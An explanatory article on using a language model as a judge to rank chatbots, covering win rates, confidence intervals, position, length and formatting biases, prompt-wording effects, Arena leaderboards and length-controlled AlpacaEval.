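# Comparing chatbots with an LLM judge, and how many prompts a ranking needs

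## Using one language model to compare two others

LLM-as-a-judge is a method for evaluating chatbots. The judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. It receives a user's prompt and two other models' answers, and outputs which answer is better. Developers repeat this over many prompts and models to produce a ranking. The method spread in 2023, after the release of GPT-4, when researchers needed a way to test chatbots on free-form conversation without paying people to read all of it.

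Most older tests of language models come with an answer key. In MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions, each answer is a letter that a few lines of code can check. But an answer key misses much of what people want from a chatbot. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that starts with an MMLU question about what happens when the Federal Reserve buys bonds. LLaMA-13B, a raw language model, and Vicuna-13B, the same model after further training on conversations, both answered correctly that the money supply grows. The researchers then asked both models for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B gave three variations on "increasing the money supply", while Vicuna-13B explained the effects on interest rates, inflation and jobs. Vicuna-13B's answer is clearly more useful, but both models get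 full marks on the multiple-choice question.

Nobody can write an answer key for the follow-up, because too many different answers would be good. The same is true of another prompt in that study, which asks for an engaging travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. A program can check whether each sentence starts with A, but not whether the post is engaging. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, so a good blog post about a different beach scores badly. Zheng and colleagues consider such measures ineffective for open-ended questions.

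People can compare two blog posts without an answer key, but they are slow and cost money. Zheng and colleagues had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare six models' answers to 80 questions, which yielded about 3,000 votes. Six models make fifteen pairs, so getting one opinion on every pair for every question takes 1,200 comparisons, and a seventh model adds another 480. Collecting that many human comparisons is impractical for a developer who wants to test a new version every week.

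### One prompt from start to finish

One question in the same study is "What are some business etiquette norms when doing business in Japan?" GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and Vicuna-13B each answered with a list of seven points. Both lists cover bowing, business cards, punctuality, gifts and table manners. GPT-3.5's list also includes dress code and a few phrases of Japanese, while Vicuna's includes formal meetings and indirect communication.

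GPT-4 judged an answer from GPT-3.5 against one from Vicuna. It received the question and both answers in one text, with GPT-3.5's answer first. It picked GPT-3.5's answer, and its explanation was that this answer covered a wider range of topics, such as dress code and language. The researchers then swapped the order of the answers, without changing their wording, and ran the judge again. This time GPT-4 picked Vicuna's answer, and its explanation was that this answer covered a wider range of topics, such as titles and eye contact.

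Each of those two outputs is a verdict, meaning one judgment on one prompt and one pair of answers in one order. Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the text, and it is the reason for collecting verdicts in both orders. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the same answer wins both times. If the verdicts conflict, they record a tie, so the Japan question ends in a tie. They also describe an option that needs only one verdict per prompt, which is to put the answers in random order and rely on the advantage of first place evening out over many prompts.

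A tie under the first rule can mean either that the answers are about equally good or that the judge is too erratic to detect a difference between them. The first explanation is plausible for two such similar lists, but the tie alone does not confirm it.

### From verdicts to a ranking

One prompt shows next to nothing about which model is better overall, so the next step is to repeat the procedure and add up. Take an invented case. Two models answer 80 prompts, and after both orders model A has 36 wins, model B has 24, and 20 prompts end in a tie. The win rate is the share of prompts on which a model's answer wins, with each tie counting as half a win:

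win rate of A = (36 + ½ × 20) / 80 = 57.5%

Model B's win rate is then 42.5%, since the two rates always add up to 100%. A win rate doesn't show how many of the comparisons were ties. A rate of 50% can come from forty clear wins for each model or from eighty ties.

The win rate also depends on chance. Another 80 prompts of the same kind would have given a somewhat different figure, and a confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If the comparison were repeated many times with fresh prompts, about 95 in 100 of the 95% intervals calculated would contain the true win rate. In the example, each prompt contributes 1, ½ or 0 to model A's total, and these values have a standard deviation of about 0.43. Dividing this by the square root of 80 and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of roughly 9 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 48% to 67%. Because this range includes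 50%, model A may not be better at all, even though it won 1.5 times as many prompts as the other model.

All of this is pairwise comparison, where the judge sees two answers and picks one. The alternative is pointwise scoring, where the judge sees one answer and scores it, for instance from 1 to 10, so there is no order to swap and no opponent to choose. Zheng and colleagues warn that pointwise scores may miss subtle differences between two particular models. The two etiquette lists, for example, might well both get an 8. They also warn that pointwise scores probably shift more than pairwise results when someone replaces the judge.

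A baseline design compares every model with one fixed reference model and ranks the models by their win rates against it. A round-robin compares every model with every other model on every prompt. It ranks them by average win rate or by Bradley-Terry ratings, which are strength scores fitted so that the differences between them predict the win rates. For 20 models and 500 prompts, with each pair judged in both orders and a reference model from outside the 20, the baseline design takes 20,000 judgments and the round-robin takes 190,000.

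| Design | Judgments for 20 models | Extra judgments for a 21st |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scoring | 10,000 | 500 |
| Baseline design | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Round-robin | 190,000 | 20,000 |

Comparing each model with a single baseline takes fewer comparisons than testing every pair, but it ranks the models indirectly. The judge may never compare two of the top models with each other, and if both beat the baseline on 95% of prompts, it is hard to tell which is better.

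### The first benchmarks

The method first reached a wide audience in March 2023, when a team from Berkeley and several other universities, soon known as LMSYS, announced the release of its Vicuna chatbot. To show that Vicuna was good, the team wrote 80 questions with GPT-4's help, collected answers from five chatbots, and had GPT-4 score two answers at a time, each out of 10 (LMSYS, *Vicuna*, 2023). Each pair consisted of Vicuna's answer and one from another chatbot.

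This method combined pairwise comparison with pointwise scoring, and an answer's score depended on the answer it was compared with. The same Vicuna answers to the 80 questions earned 704 points next to those of Alpaca, a weaker model, but 638 next to ChatGPT's, a difference of about 0.8 points per question. The headline result also depended on the choice of statistic. Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's, but GPT-4 scored Vicuna's answer as equal or better on only 45% of the questions. LMSYS called the exercise "fun and non-scientific" and asked for more rigorous work.

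MT-Bench followed in June 2023, from largely the same people. It has 80 questions of two turns each, a first request and a follow-up. The standard score is the average over all 160 turns, with GPT-4 rating each answer separately from 1 to 10 rather than against a reference model's answer. Zheng and colleagues, who introduced the benchmark, also ran pairwise comparisons and checked them against human votes. Their study did much to get the method accepted.

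Later benchmarks used more prompts. Arena-Hard (2024) has 500. According to *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), it follows the baseline design, comparing each model's answers with those of GPT-4-0314, the March 2023 version of GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo judges every pair in both orders, which gives 1,000 verdicts per model. The confidence intervals come from bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing results, recomputes the win rate for each, and uses the spread of those win rates as the margin of error. The same paper lists AlpacaEval 2.0, another automatic benchmark that reports win rates, as using 800 prompts per model.

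The Vicuna comparison, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard all used versions of GPT-4 as judges. Measurements of how well these judges performed describe models that are now several generations old, and a newer judge may do better or make different errors.

### Arena

Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Arena, a much larger project in which people do the judging. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is a public website that began at Berkeley in April 2023. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer before the site reveals the models' names. LMSYS launched Arena-Hard with the post *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), arguing that a good benchmark must separate models reliably, reflect human preference, and change often enough that developers cannot tune their models to it. Taking prompts from live traffic helps with the last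 two requirements.

Arena has grown from the 42,000 votes behind LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) to more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly users by mid-2026. That is about one vote for every eight or nine conversations. Not all the votes concern text now, since the site runs separate leaderboards for web development, images, video and other uses. Arena also sells AI model developers detailed analyses of how their models perform, so some of the companies it ranks are potential customers. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, put its annualized revenue at $100 million in June 2026. In October investors valued it at $3.1 billion, and *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) adds that it has moved beyond preference votes to measuring factual accuracy and how models perform as agents.

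Even at this size, the weekly text leaderboard cannot put every model in order. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a digest of the rankings by the Chinese news site IT之家, listed Claude Fable 5 first on 7 September with a rating of 1507 ± 5 from 27,189 votes, and Claude Opus 4.6 second with 1505 ± 4 from 72,099 votes. The two intervals overlap almost completely, so the order of these two models means little. By late November the top places had changed and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527, but places seven to ten were still within two points of each other, according to that week's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). The digest treats gaps inside the margin of error as ties and notes that the votes record what users like rather than test ability.

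### When to trust a ranking

An LLM judge can produce tens of thousands of verdicts without waiting for visitors, but the resulting ranking is trustworthy only if those verdicts are sound. On the Japan question, GPT-4 gave opposite verdicts and nearly the same reason for both. The prompts must also separate the models. Any two competent chatbots can write a decent list of etiquette rules, so a benchmark full of such prompts would end mostly in ties, however good the judge was.

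In the worked example, 80 prompts left a range of nearly nineteen percentage points, and more prompts would have narrowed it. But more prompts don't correct a judge's consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers. Because the error is in the same direction every time, a larger sample only makes the wrong ranking look more certain. Detecting this bias requires a second judge or human raters.

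## What the judge is asked

An LLM judge receives the user's prompt, the two answers and an instruction that specifies what to look for, whether to explain its choice and which verdicts it may return. The benchmark's designers decide what the instruction says, and changing it can change the verdicts even when the judge and the answers stay the same.

### Arena-Hard's instruction

Arena-Hard's instruction makes the judge answer the user's prompt itself before it evaluates the two models' answers. The judge must compare both answers with its own and correct any mistakes. It then considers whether each answer is helpful, relevant and concise, whether it is creative when the prompt calls for it, and whether it leaves out anything important. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* includes an example in which the user asks for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music as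 plain text. The judge composed its own tune in D major before evaluating the tunes by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

A judge that attempts the task first can check the answers against its own. This helps most in maths and programming, where a wrong solution can look convincing. But a judge that gets the problem wrong may mark down a correct answer for differing from its own.

The judge ends with one of five verdicts: A is significantly better, A is slightly better, the two are about equal, B is slightly better, or B is significantly better. Arena-Hard collects one verdict for each order of the answers, then needs a rule for combining them. Suppose the judge finds model A's answer significantly better when it comes first, but model B's answer slightly better after the swap. Under the rule from the MT-Bench study, conflicting verdicts make a tie, so A gets 50%. Arena-Hard counts a strong preference as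 three wins and a slight one as a single win, so A gets three wins out of four, or 75%. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) spaces the five verdicts equally, which gives A 62.5% from the same two verdicts.

### What swapping the order can and cannot fix

Collecting a verdict in each order protects against position bias. If a judge always preferred the first answer, then over 500 prompts model A would win all 500 comparisons when its answers came first, and model B would win all 500 after the swap. Each model would end with a win rate of 50%, even if A's answers were excellent and B's were gibberish. Every prompt would also contribute exactly half a win to each model, so a confidence interval based on the variation between prompts would have zero width, even though the 50% contains no information about the models.

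Real judges are usually only partly biased. Suppose A's answer is better on 70% of the prompts. The judge compares the answers properly on half of the prompts and picks whichever answer comes first on the other half.

A's win rate when shown first: ½ × 100% + ½ × 70% = 85%

A's win rate when shown second: ½ × 0% + ½ × 70% = 35%

Average: 60%

Swapping the order of the answers cancels the judge's average bias toward the first one, because that bias helps A in one order exactly as much as it hurts A in the other. But A's average win rate is still 60% rather than 70%, because half the prompts gave no information about quality. A's lead over B shrinks from 40 points to 20, and the benchmark needs about twice as many prompts to detect it.

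This example assumes that the biased half of the prompts is no different from the rest. However, *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) cites a study of twelve judges and more than 100,000 comparisons which found that position bias is strongest when the two answers are similar in quality. If two answers are equally good, half a win each is a fair result, and the loss is smaller than in the example.

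Showing two models' answers in a fixed order gives one model the advantage of being shown first on every prompt. If each pair of answers appears in only one order, position bias can even make a judge prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Two, three, four or five options

The simplest instruction allows only two verdicts, A or B. Some instructions add a tie as a third option, and a five-step scale also records how strong the preference is. A four-step scale records strength but doesn't allow ties, so the judge has to prefer one answer.

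*Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024) tested how these formats affect consistency between the two orders. Its council was made up of 20 language models that judged one another's advice on personal dilemmas. For this test, each model compared three answers to a single dilemma about a fight with a best friend. Two were serious attempts, and the third was a generic expression of sympathy. Each model saw every pair ten times in each order, half of them with a slightly reworded instruction.

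With the temperature set to zero to minimise randomness in their output, judges picked the same answer in both orders 91% of the time when they only had to say which was better. This fell to 80% when they also had to say how strong their preference was. A change from "significantly" to "slightly" better still counted as consistent, so the finer scale did not automatically lower the figure. Leaving out the tie option made little difference at this temperature.

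The test was too small to settle which format is best. With four options, 17 of the 20 judges scored exactly 50% or 100% for consistency, as one would expect from a handful of pairs. The test also failed to predict consistency in the main study, where the same judges used the four-option format on 100 dilemmas. They compared each model's answers with those of Qwen1.5-32B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, in both orders. GPT-4o's consistency fell from 100% in the test to 50.8% in the main study, and Qwen1.5-32B's own consistency as a judge fell from 100% to 23.5%.

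The average over all 20 judges was 49.2%, about the same as for two coin flips, which would pick the same answer half the time. Unlike coin flips, though, a judge's contradictions mostly went in one direction. GPT-4o favoured the first answer in 47.5% of the pairs and the second in only 1.7%, while Qwen1.5-72B favoured the second in 72.7% and the first in 0.4%. Across the whole council, these opposite biases partly cancelled, leaving 30.0% for the first answer and 20.9% for the second. A group's average bias can therefore look modest even when individual judges are heavily biased.

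More consistent judges also tended to produce more useful rankings. Claude 3 Opus, the most consistent judge at 74.6%, produced non-overlapping confidence intervals for 72.6% of model pairs, compared with 25.3% for Qwen1.5-32B, the least consistent. Judges that often expressed strong preferences tended to separate the models less well, which is a reason to be cautious about counting a strong preference as three wins.

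Zhao and colleagues left out ties to force a choice, but when two pieces of advice were similar, the judge may have chosen by position. Allowing ties would probably have led to fewer contradictions. It would have changed the win rates less, because two ties and two equally strong but contradictory verdicts both give each model half the credit.

These judges date from 2024, and newer ones look more balanced. Bellibatlu and colleagues showed 25 judges, most of them newer, pairs of chatbot answers in both orders and allowed only A or B as the verdict. The median judge picked the first answer 50.4% of the time. The test was easier than the council's because it included only pairs on which a clear majority of human voters had agreed. A judge can also pick the first answer half the time and still contradict itself when the order is swapped, if it favors the first position on some pairs and the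 second on equally many others.

### Reference answers, checklists and reasoning

A designer can also give the judge more help. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares several kinds of help on RewardBench, a collection of prompts each paired with a better and a worse answer. The judges were small open models from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, which can write out their reasoning before the verdict or skip it. Every judge saw every pair of answers in both orders. For the largest judge, with 4 billion parameters, the share of correct verdicts was as follows:

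| What the judge gets | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and two answers only | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% |
| A reference answer as well | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% |
| A rubric as well | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% |
| No extra material, but reasoning first | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% |

Reasoning first helped most on the hard chat prompts and on the reasoning tasks, which include maths and code. It brought almost no improvement on easy chat prompts. It also raised consistency between the two orders from 83% to 91% on average, but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation.

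The rubric, a checklist written for each category, worked best on safety prompts, where the right verdict depends on a policy that the judge cannot work out from the answers alone. The rubric listed what a proper refusal contains and penalised both hedging and refusing harmless requests. This kind of help added little on reasoning tasks, presumably because a list of criteria does not solve the problem for the judge.

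The reference answers came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model than the judge, so the gain does not carry over directly to Arena-Hard, where the judge writes its own reference. The judge must also be capable enough to benefit from a reference. The smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, fell from 64% to 57% on easy chat prompts when given one.

A short explanation before the verdict makes less difference for a stronger judge. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, asked judges to say which of two RewardBench answers was better, with or without a brief explanation first. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, was right 69% of the time with the explanation and 59% without it. GPT-4o scored 88.4% with it and 89.7% without. On pairs from MT-Bench, the explanation raised GPT-4o's score slightly, from 85.6% to 86.3%.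 These results do not contradict the Qwen study, because these explanations were a few sentences written on request, while the Qwen models had a built-in reasoning mode.

### Reading the judge's probabilities

A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, and the judge's verdict is normally the most likely word. This discards information about how strongly the judge prefers an answer. Suppose a judge gives model A's answer a 90% chance of being better when it comes first. After the swap, it gives model B's answer, now in first place, only 60%. The most likely verdict is the first answer both times, so each model gets half a win. But the average probability for A is (90% + 40%) / 2 = 65%, so the judge leans towards A, a preference that position bias hid in the two verdicts.

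Wang and colleagues compared the two methods across four judges, three ways of asking and several sets of prompts. The average was more accurate than the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 cases. In pairwise comparison, GPT-4o gained only 0.2 points on RewardBench with an explanation and 0.8 without. Llama-3.1-8B gained 5 points with an explanation and nearly 10 without.

Pointwise scoring also benefits from averaging, because whole-number scores produce many ties. When GPT-4o scored each answer in a pair separately, on a scale of 1 to 9, its most likely score was the same for both answers in 17% of the RewardBench pairs. The probability-weighted average score identified the better answer in 72% of those ties.

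Asking a judge to explain its reasoning first makes the probabilities of its verdict somewhat less informative, because once it has written an explanation in favour of one answer, the verdict is nearly certain. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's pairwise verdicts on RewardBench was 0.065 without an explanation and 0.002 with one, which leaves almost no uncertainty to measure. Some providers also don't give access to the probabilities.

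### Running the judge again, and rewording the instruction

To measure the effect of an instruction, we need to know how often verdicts change when the judge is rerun on the same input. Yorke took answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts from two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, and had a third, GPT-4.1, judge them repeatedly at temperature zero. Even at that setting, the output of a model on a provider's servers can still vary. Over three identical runs, GPT-4.1 mini scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. These scores differ by at most 1.2 points, but an average of 21.2% of the prompts changed between win, tie and loss from one run to another.

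Most of these changes were to or from a tie, and only 2.0% of the prompts switched from one winner to the other. The changes also largely cancelled out. Of the 105 prompts that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini. Yorke deliberately chose two closely matched models, so a more lopsided pair would probably show fewer changes. Still, a difference of one point can matter on a crowded leaderboard. Under Arena-Hard's own scoring, GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models in the three runs.

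Yorke then changed the instruction. Asking for the verdict alone, without reasoning, had the largest effect. GPT-4.1 mini's score fell by 4.1 points, and 41.6% of the prompts had a different outcome than under the standard instruction. The share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. This variant also dropped the steps in which the judge writes its own answer and looks for errors, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause.

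Some of these ties may come from position bias, since Yorke also records a tie when the judge favours whichever answer comes first by the same amount in both orders. The shorter instruction may have made the judge less decisive or more biased by position. It did make the judge more repeatable, with only 5.6% of outcomes changing on a rerun. Repeatability alone doesn't show that the judge is good, since a judge that always picked the first answer would also give the same outcomes on every rerun.

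Smaller changes of wording have smaller effects. Bellibatlu and colleagues built a benchmark of 880 items to isolate these effects. Each item comes with two instructions that have the same meaning but different wording. For example, one might use "factually correct" where the other uses "accurate". The judge also receives the same instruction twice, to measure how often its answer changes without any rewording. The effect of rewording is the difference between the rate of agreement across the two wordings and the rate when the instruction is repeated.

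When judges chose the better of two chatbot answers, rewording the judge's instructions changed verdicts an average of 4.5 percentage points more often than repeating the same wording did. The difference ranged from almost zero for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 13 points for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The estimate rests on 130 pairs of answers and includes no OpenAI models. After allowing for the tendency of models from the same company to behave alike, the researchers could not establish that the average difference exceeded 2 points, their threshold for practical importance.

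The loss was much larger, at 18 points, when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. Merging the five ratings into "high" and "low" reduced it to 7 points, because many of the changes had been between neighbouring ratings. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found a similar sensitivity in ten reasoning models that rated sentences or marked answers as right or wrong. Changing the rating scale moved one measure of bias by up to 0.93 points, and more detailed instructions made judges up to 28.9 percentage points less lenient, although their accuracy rarely changed.

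Pairwise comparison avoids part of this problem. If a new wording makes the judge stricter, it is stricter with both answers, so the better one can still win. Pointwise scores are comparable only if the judge gets exactly the same instruction for every model. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) argues that changing the rubric and scale is a cheaper way to improve a benchmark than adding prompts or judges, and that designers almost never consider varying them.

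### Whether verdicts follow the criteria

The judge may not assess accuracy, completeness and style independently, even when the instruction lists them as separate criteria. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that language models often confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance, so a score for one partly reflects the other.

In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard answers on correctness, completeness, style, conciseness and safety. The researchers then applied factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities behind many correlated scores. One factor, which they named "quality", dominated three of the five criteria almost equally. Its loadings, which measure how closely a score follows the factor, were 0.81 for correctness, 0.84 for completeness and 0.81 for style. The published loadings imply a correlation of about 0.8 between the correctness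 and style scores. Conciseness was almost unrelated to correctness.

If correctness and style scores nearly always rise and fall together, the judge may be scoring one general impression under several names. But stronger models also tend to write answers that are both more accurate and better presented, so even a judge that assessed each criterion perfectly would produce correlated scores. We cannot distinguish these explanations from the factor analysis, because it includes no independent measure of which answers were correct.

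Changing the criteria is a more direct test. One of Yorke's variants told GPT-4.1 to put factual and technical accuracy first, even when the less accurate answer was more helpful. It also removed the step in which the judge writes its own answer. The total score moved by only half a point, and 26.9% of the prompts changed outcome, 6.7 percentage points more than expected from repeated runs of the two instructions. The new criteria had some effect, but it was small compared with the judge's ordinary variation between runs. All the prompts concerned coding or maths, where accuracy already matters most under the standard instruction, so even a judge that followed its criteria closely might have changed few verdicts. A better test would pair a correct, plainly written answer with a wrong but polished one, so that accuracy and style favour different answers.

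## Length, style and self-preference

An LLM judge makes both random and systematic errors. Random errors, such as the changed verdicts in Yorke's reruns, mostly cancel out over many prompts. A systematic error is a preference for something other than quality, such as length, and it helps the same models on prompt after prompt.

Length bias is harder to detect than position bias, which is easy to detect because swapping the order of two answers doesn't change their quality. A longer answer often contains more useful information, so a judge that usually picks the longer one may be biased or may be right.

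### Long answers

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four language models summarise 200 Guardian science articles and four judges compare the summaries. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, even though winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. After each model revised its summary to roughly a fixed length, the longer summary won 57%. Length, or material that came with it, had evidently decided many of the earlier verdicts. The revisions also changed the content, so the drop doesn't measure bias alone.

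A cleaner test uses answers that differ in length but not in quality. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, wrote 50 such pairs, with one answer about 2.8 times as long as the other. An unbiased judge should call each one a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs where the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share where it preferred the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter answer at −0.12. All five could still recognise a complete answer, picking it 88% to 100% of the time when the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one.

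In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including the same five, and found almost no length bias. On pairs of MT-Bench answers, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. The results may conflict with Soumik's because the two studies used different kinds of answer pairs. Soumik's pairs differ in little besides length, while ordinary answers from two models also differ in accuracy and completeness, which can outweigh or offset a preference for length. So a near-zero correlation is weak evidence that a judge is unbiased, and a high bias score on matched pairs may overstate the effect on a normal benchmark.

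Stronger judges do seem less susceptible. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, built sets of 30 answers out of true and false statements and padded some answers with authoritative-sounding phrases that added no content. Exactly five answers in each set were fully correct. On average, Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts put only half of those five in the top five. Seven other judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, found all five, though some judged only one or two sets. GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborated answer in every pair with equal content but penalised obvious filler, so word count alone was not what misled the weaker judges.

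### Heavy formatting

Chatbots format their answers with markdown, a simple code for headers, bold text and lists. Soumik tested its effect on LLM judges using pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76 in favour of markdown, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 +0.68, Llama 3.3 70B +0.40 and GPT-4o +0.10. If a judge declares no ties, a score of +0.76 means it picked the markdown version 88% of the time.

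Some of this might be a reasonable preference for text that is easier to read. In a small human comparison, two people judged 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every LLM judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs. Style also affects human voters. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reported that Arena's ranking changed after a correction for length and markdown.

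An LLM judge may give more weight to surface features when it sees two answers side by side. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, used 319 pairs in which the worse answer looks good but doesn't follow the instruction. GPT-4o-mini identified the better answer 78% of the time when it scored each answer separately and 68% when it compared them directly. On ordinary MT-Bench pairs, direct comparison was more accurate, at 67% compared with 62% for separate scoring. The researchers also read 100 explanations that had led to wrong verdicts, and 64 correctly described the worse answer's flaws. When GPT-4o-mini assessed each answer separately before comparing them, its accuracy on the deceptive pairs returned to 78%. GPT-4o, a stronger judge, was only two percentage points less accurate with direct comparison than with separate scoring.

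### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval compares each model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo, which is also the judge. A developer could raise a model's score just by asking for longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own standard answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they asked it to be concise, the win rate fell to 22.9%.

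Their correction is a regression that predicts the judge's verdict on each prompt:

P(model beats baseline) = logistic(θ + φ × tanh(d / s) + ψ × γ)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number z into a probability. The other symbols are:

- θ is the model's strength relative to the baseline.
- d is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, so that each extra word matters less as the gap grows.
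- φ is the effect of length on the verdicts for this model.
- γ is the difficulty of the prompt for the baseline, and ψ is how far that difficulty affects this model's chances.

The researchers first estimate the difficulty of each prompt from all the models together. They then fit θ, φ and ψ for one model at a time, so adding a new model doesn't change the old scores. Finally they set d to zero, which removes the length term, and average over the prompts:

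length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of logistic(θ + ψ × γ)

A hypothetical model with θ = −0.4 and φ = 0.9 answers a prompt where γ is zero, and its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is 0.9 × tanh(1), or about 0.69, so the predicted chance of winning is logistic(0.29), or 57%. At equal length it would be logistic(−0.4), or 40%, so the extra length alone makes the model the predicted winner.

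The correction narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's scores between the concise and the detailed instruction from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the score of a June 2023 version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers from 15.8% to 30.2%, moving it up 20 places on the leaderboard.

A developer can exploit the correction by cutting a model's bad answers down to a few characters. The regression may then attribute the losses to length and predict many wins at equal length. Doing this to GPT-4's answers raised the corrected score to 25.9%, while the raw win rate was 3.7%. Dubois and colleagues therefore added a penalty that keeps φ small, which lowered the manipulated score to 12.2%.

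The regression also needs both long and short answers from each model. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If a model's answers are longer than the baseline's on all 805 prompts, its win rate at equal length is an extrapolation.

### Style control

Style control extends the same idea to formatting. It adds four differences in style to the Bradley-Terry model:

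P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃ + c₄z₄)

Here β_A and β_B are the two models' strengths. The four z values compare the answers' length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and their density of headers, bold text and lists. Each c measures how much the corresponding feature affects the verdict. The ranking uses only the β values, as if all answers had the same style. This regression fits one set of style effects for all models, while AlpacaEval's fits a separate length effect for each model.

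As *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* describes, each difference is relative:

z = (feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

Dividing the difference in length by the combined length gives about 0.02 for responses of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for responses of 40 and 20 tokens, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. The result is then put on a common scale.

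The researchers tested style control on Arena-Hard by giving Llama-3.1-70B different instructions about how to write. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge.

| Instruction to Llama-3.1-70B | Average tokens | Score | Score with style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 606 | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| As much detail as possible | 834 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| As much markdown as possible | 601 | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| No markdown | 522 | 37.5 | 39.9 |
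| Be chatty | 623 | 44.3 | 39.5 |

Asking for more detail raised the score by nine points. With style control, however, the detailed version scored slightly lower than the standard one, at 39.8 against 41.7. The same reversal occurred with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

The markdown result is harder to interpret. Extra markdown gained the model only 0.4 points, but style control subtracted ten. Perhaps the heavily formatted answers were worse in substance and the formatting hid this. The correction may also be too strong for answers with unusually heavy formatting, since one set of coefficients has to fit every model. Without an independent measure of the answers' quality, the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

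### When length is part of quality

A complete answer is often longer than an incomplete one, so a correction for length can remove credit for completeness. Xu and colleagues found this on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries rated for quality by people, who tended to give longer summaries higher scores. With the length correction, their method found 43% of the best summaries, down from 52%.

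They also show why the verdicts alone may not reveal whether a correction is justified. Suppose each answer has a quality q and a fixed length x, and the judge responds to q + cx, where c is the length bias. Now add δx to each answer's quality and subtract δ from the bias:

(q + δx) + (c − δ)x = q + cx

Every comparison has the same probability as before. If longer answers are better, a judge with no length bias gives the same verdicts as a biased judge comparing answers of equal quality. More comparisons don't help, and a 26-fold increase gave no information about c. A program that still reports a value for c gets it from a prior assumption that quality and length are unrelated. In simulations, the correction helped when this assumption was roughly true and did harm when the correlation between quality and length exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up.

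AlpacaEval is in a better position because the proof assumes one fixed length for each item in the ranking, while a model on AlpacaEval writes 805 answers of different lengths. The regression can therefore test whether the model wins more often when its answer is relatively long. But a model may write more on the subjects it knows best, in which case the length effect partly reflects the quality of its answers. In *sentiment control*, Arena acknowledges a similar problem with its correction for positive tone, since tone may be correlated with the quality of the answer.

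Length control estimates only which model would win if both answers were equally long. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplifying assumption. A reader who values thoroughness can also look at the uncorrected win rate, but that figure alone is a poor guide because adding one sentence to the instructions can move it by 14 points.

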